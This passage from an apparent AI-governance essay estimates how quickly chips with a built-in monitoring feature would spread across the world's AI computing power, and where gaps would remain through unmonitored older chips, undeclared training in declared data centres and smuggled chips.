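The total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which would make g equal to 3, but its more recent figure is 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity in a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if that continues, growth in the total will settle near the same rate. So 2.6 is a reasonable current estimate of g.

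| Yearly growth factor (g) | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| 2.6 | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% | 42% |

Retirements would raise these percentages, because older chips would be retired first. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the effect is small while sales grow this fast, since chips from the last two years make up most of the total.

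The three years begin when the new chips ship. On Rubin's schedule, coverage would reach 94% six and a half to seven years after design work began. If the design phase took nine months, as Jalapeño's did, coverage would reach 94% in a little under five years.

An agreement to limit AI training could also slow this process. If developers could not use more chips for training, they might buy fewer, and g would fall. At a growth factor of 1.2, more than half of the world's computing power would still lack the feature after three years. Coverage would also be lower if some manufacturers left the feature out. If 10% of new computing power lacked it, coverage could never exceed 90%.

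Even with 94% coverage, the unmonitored 6% would equal all the computing power the world had when the new chips first shipped, and a developer needs only a small part of that to train a large model. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of top speed would complete 10^26 operations, the limit in the earlier example, in about two weeks. That many chips is only about half a percent of the number of AI chips shipped by late 2025. As training methods improve, the same chips will be able to train more capable models.

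A cluster that size would be hard to hide because it would use around 200 megawatts, at about 1,000 watts per chip and roughly as much again for cooling and other equipment. Inspectors could look for unexplained electricity demand, but they would miss forbidden training in a declared data centre that was supposed to be doing something else.

Add-on hardware could cover many of the older chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they owned the same share of the older chips and fitted add-ons to all of them, the uncovered share after three years would fall from about 6% to under 2%.

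Smuggled chips would be much harder to cover, because inspectors would have to find them before anyone could fit a device to them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.
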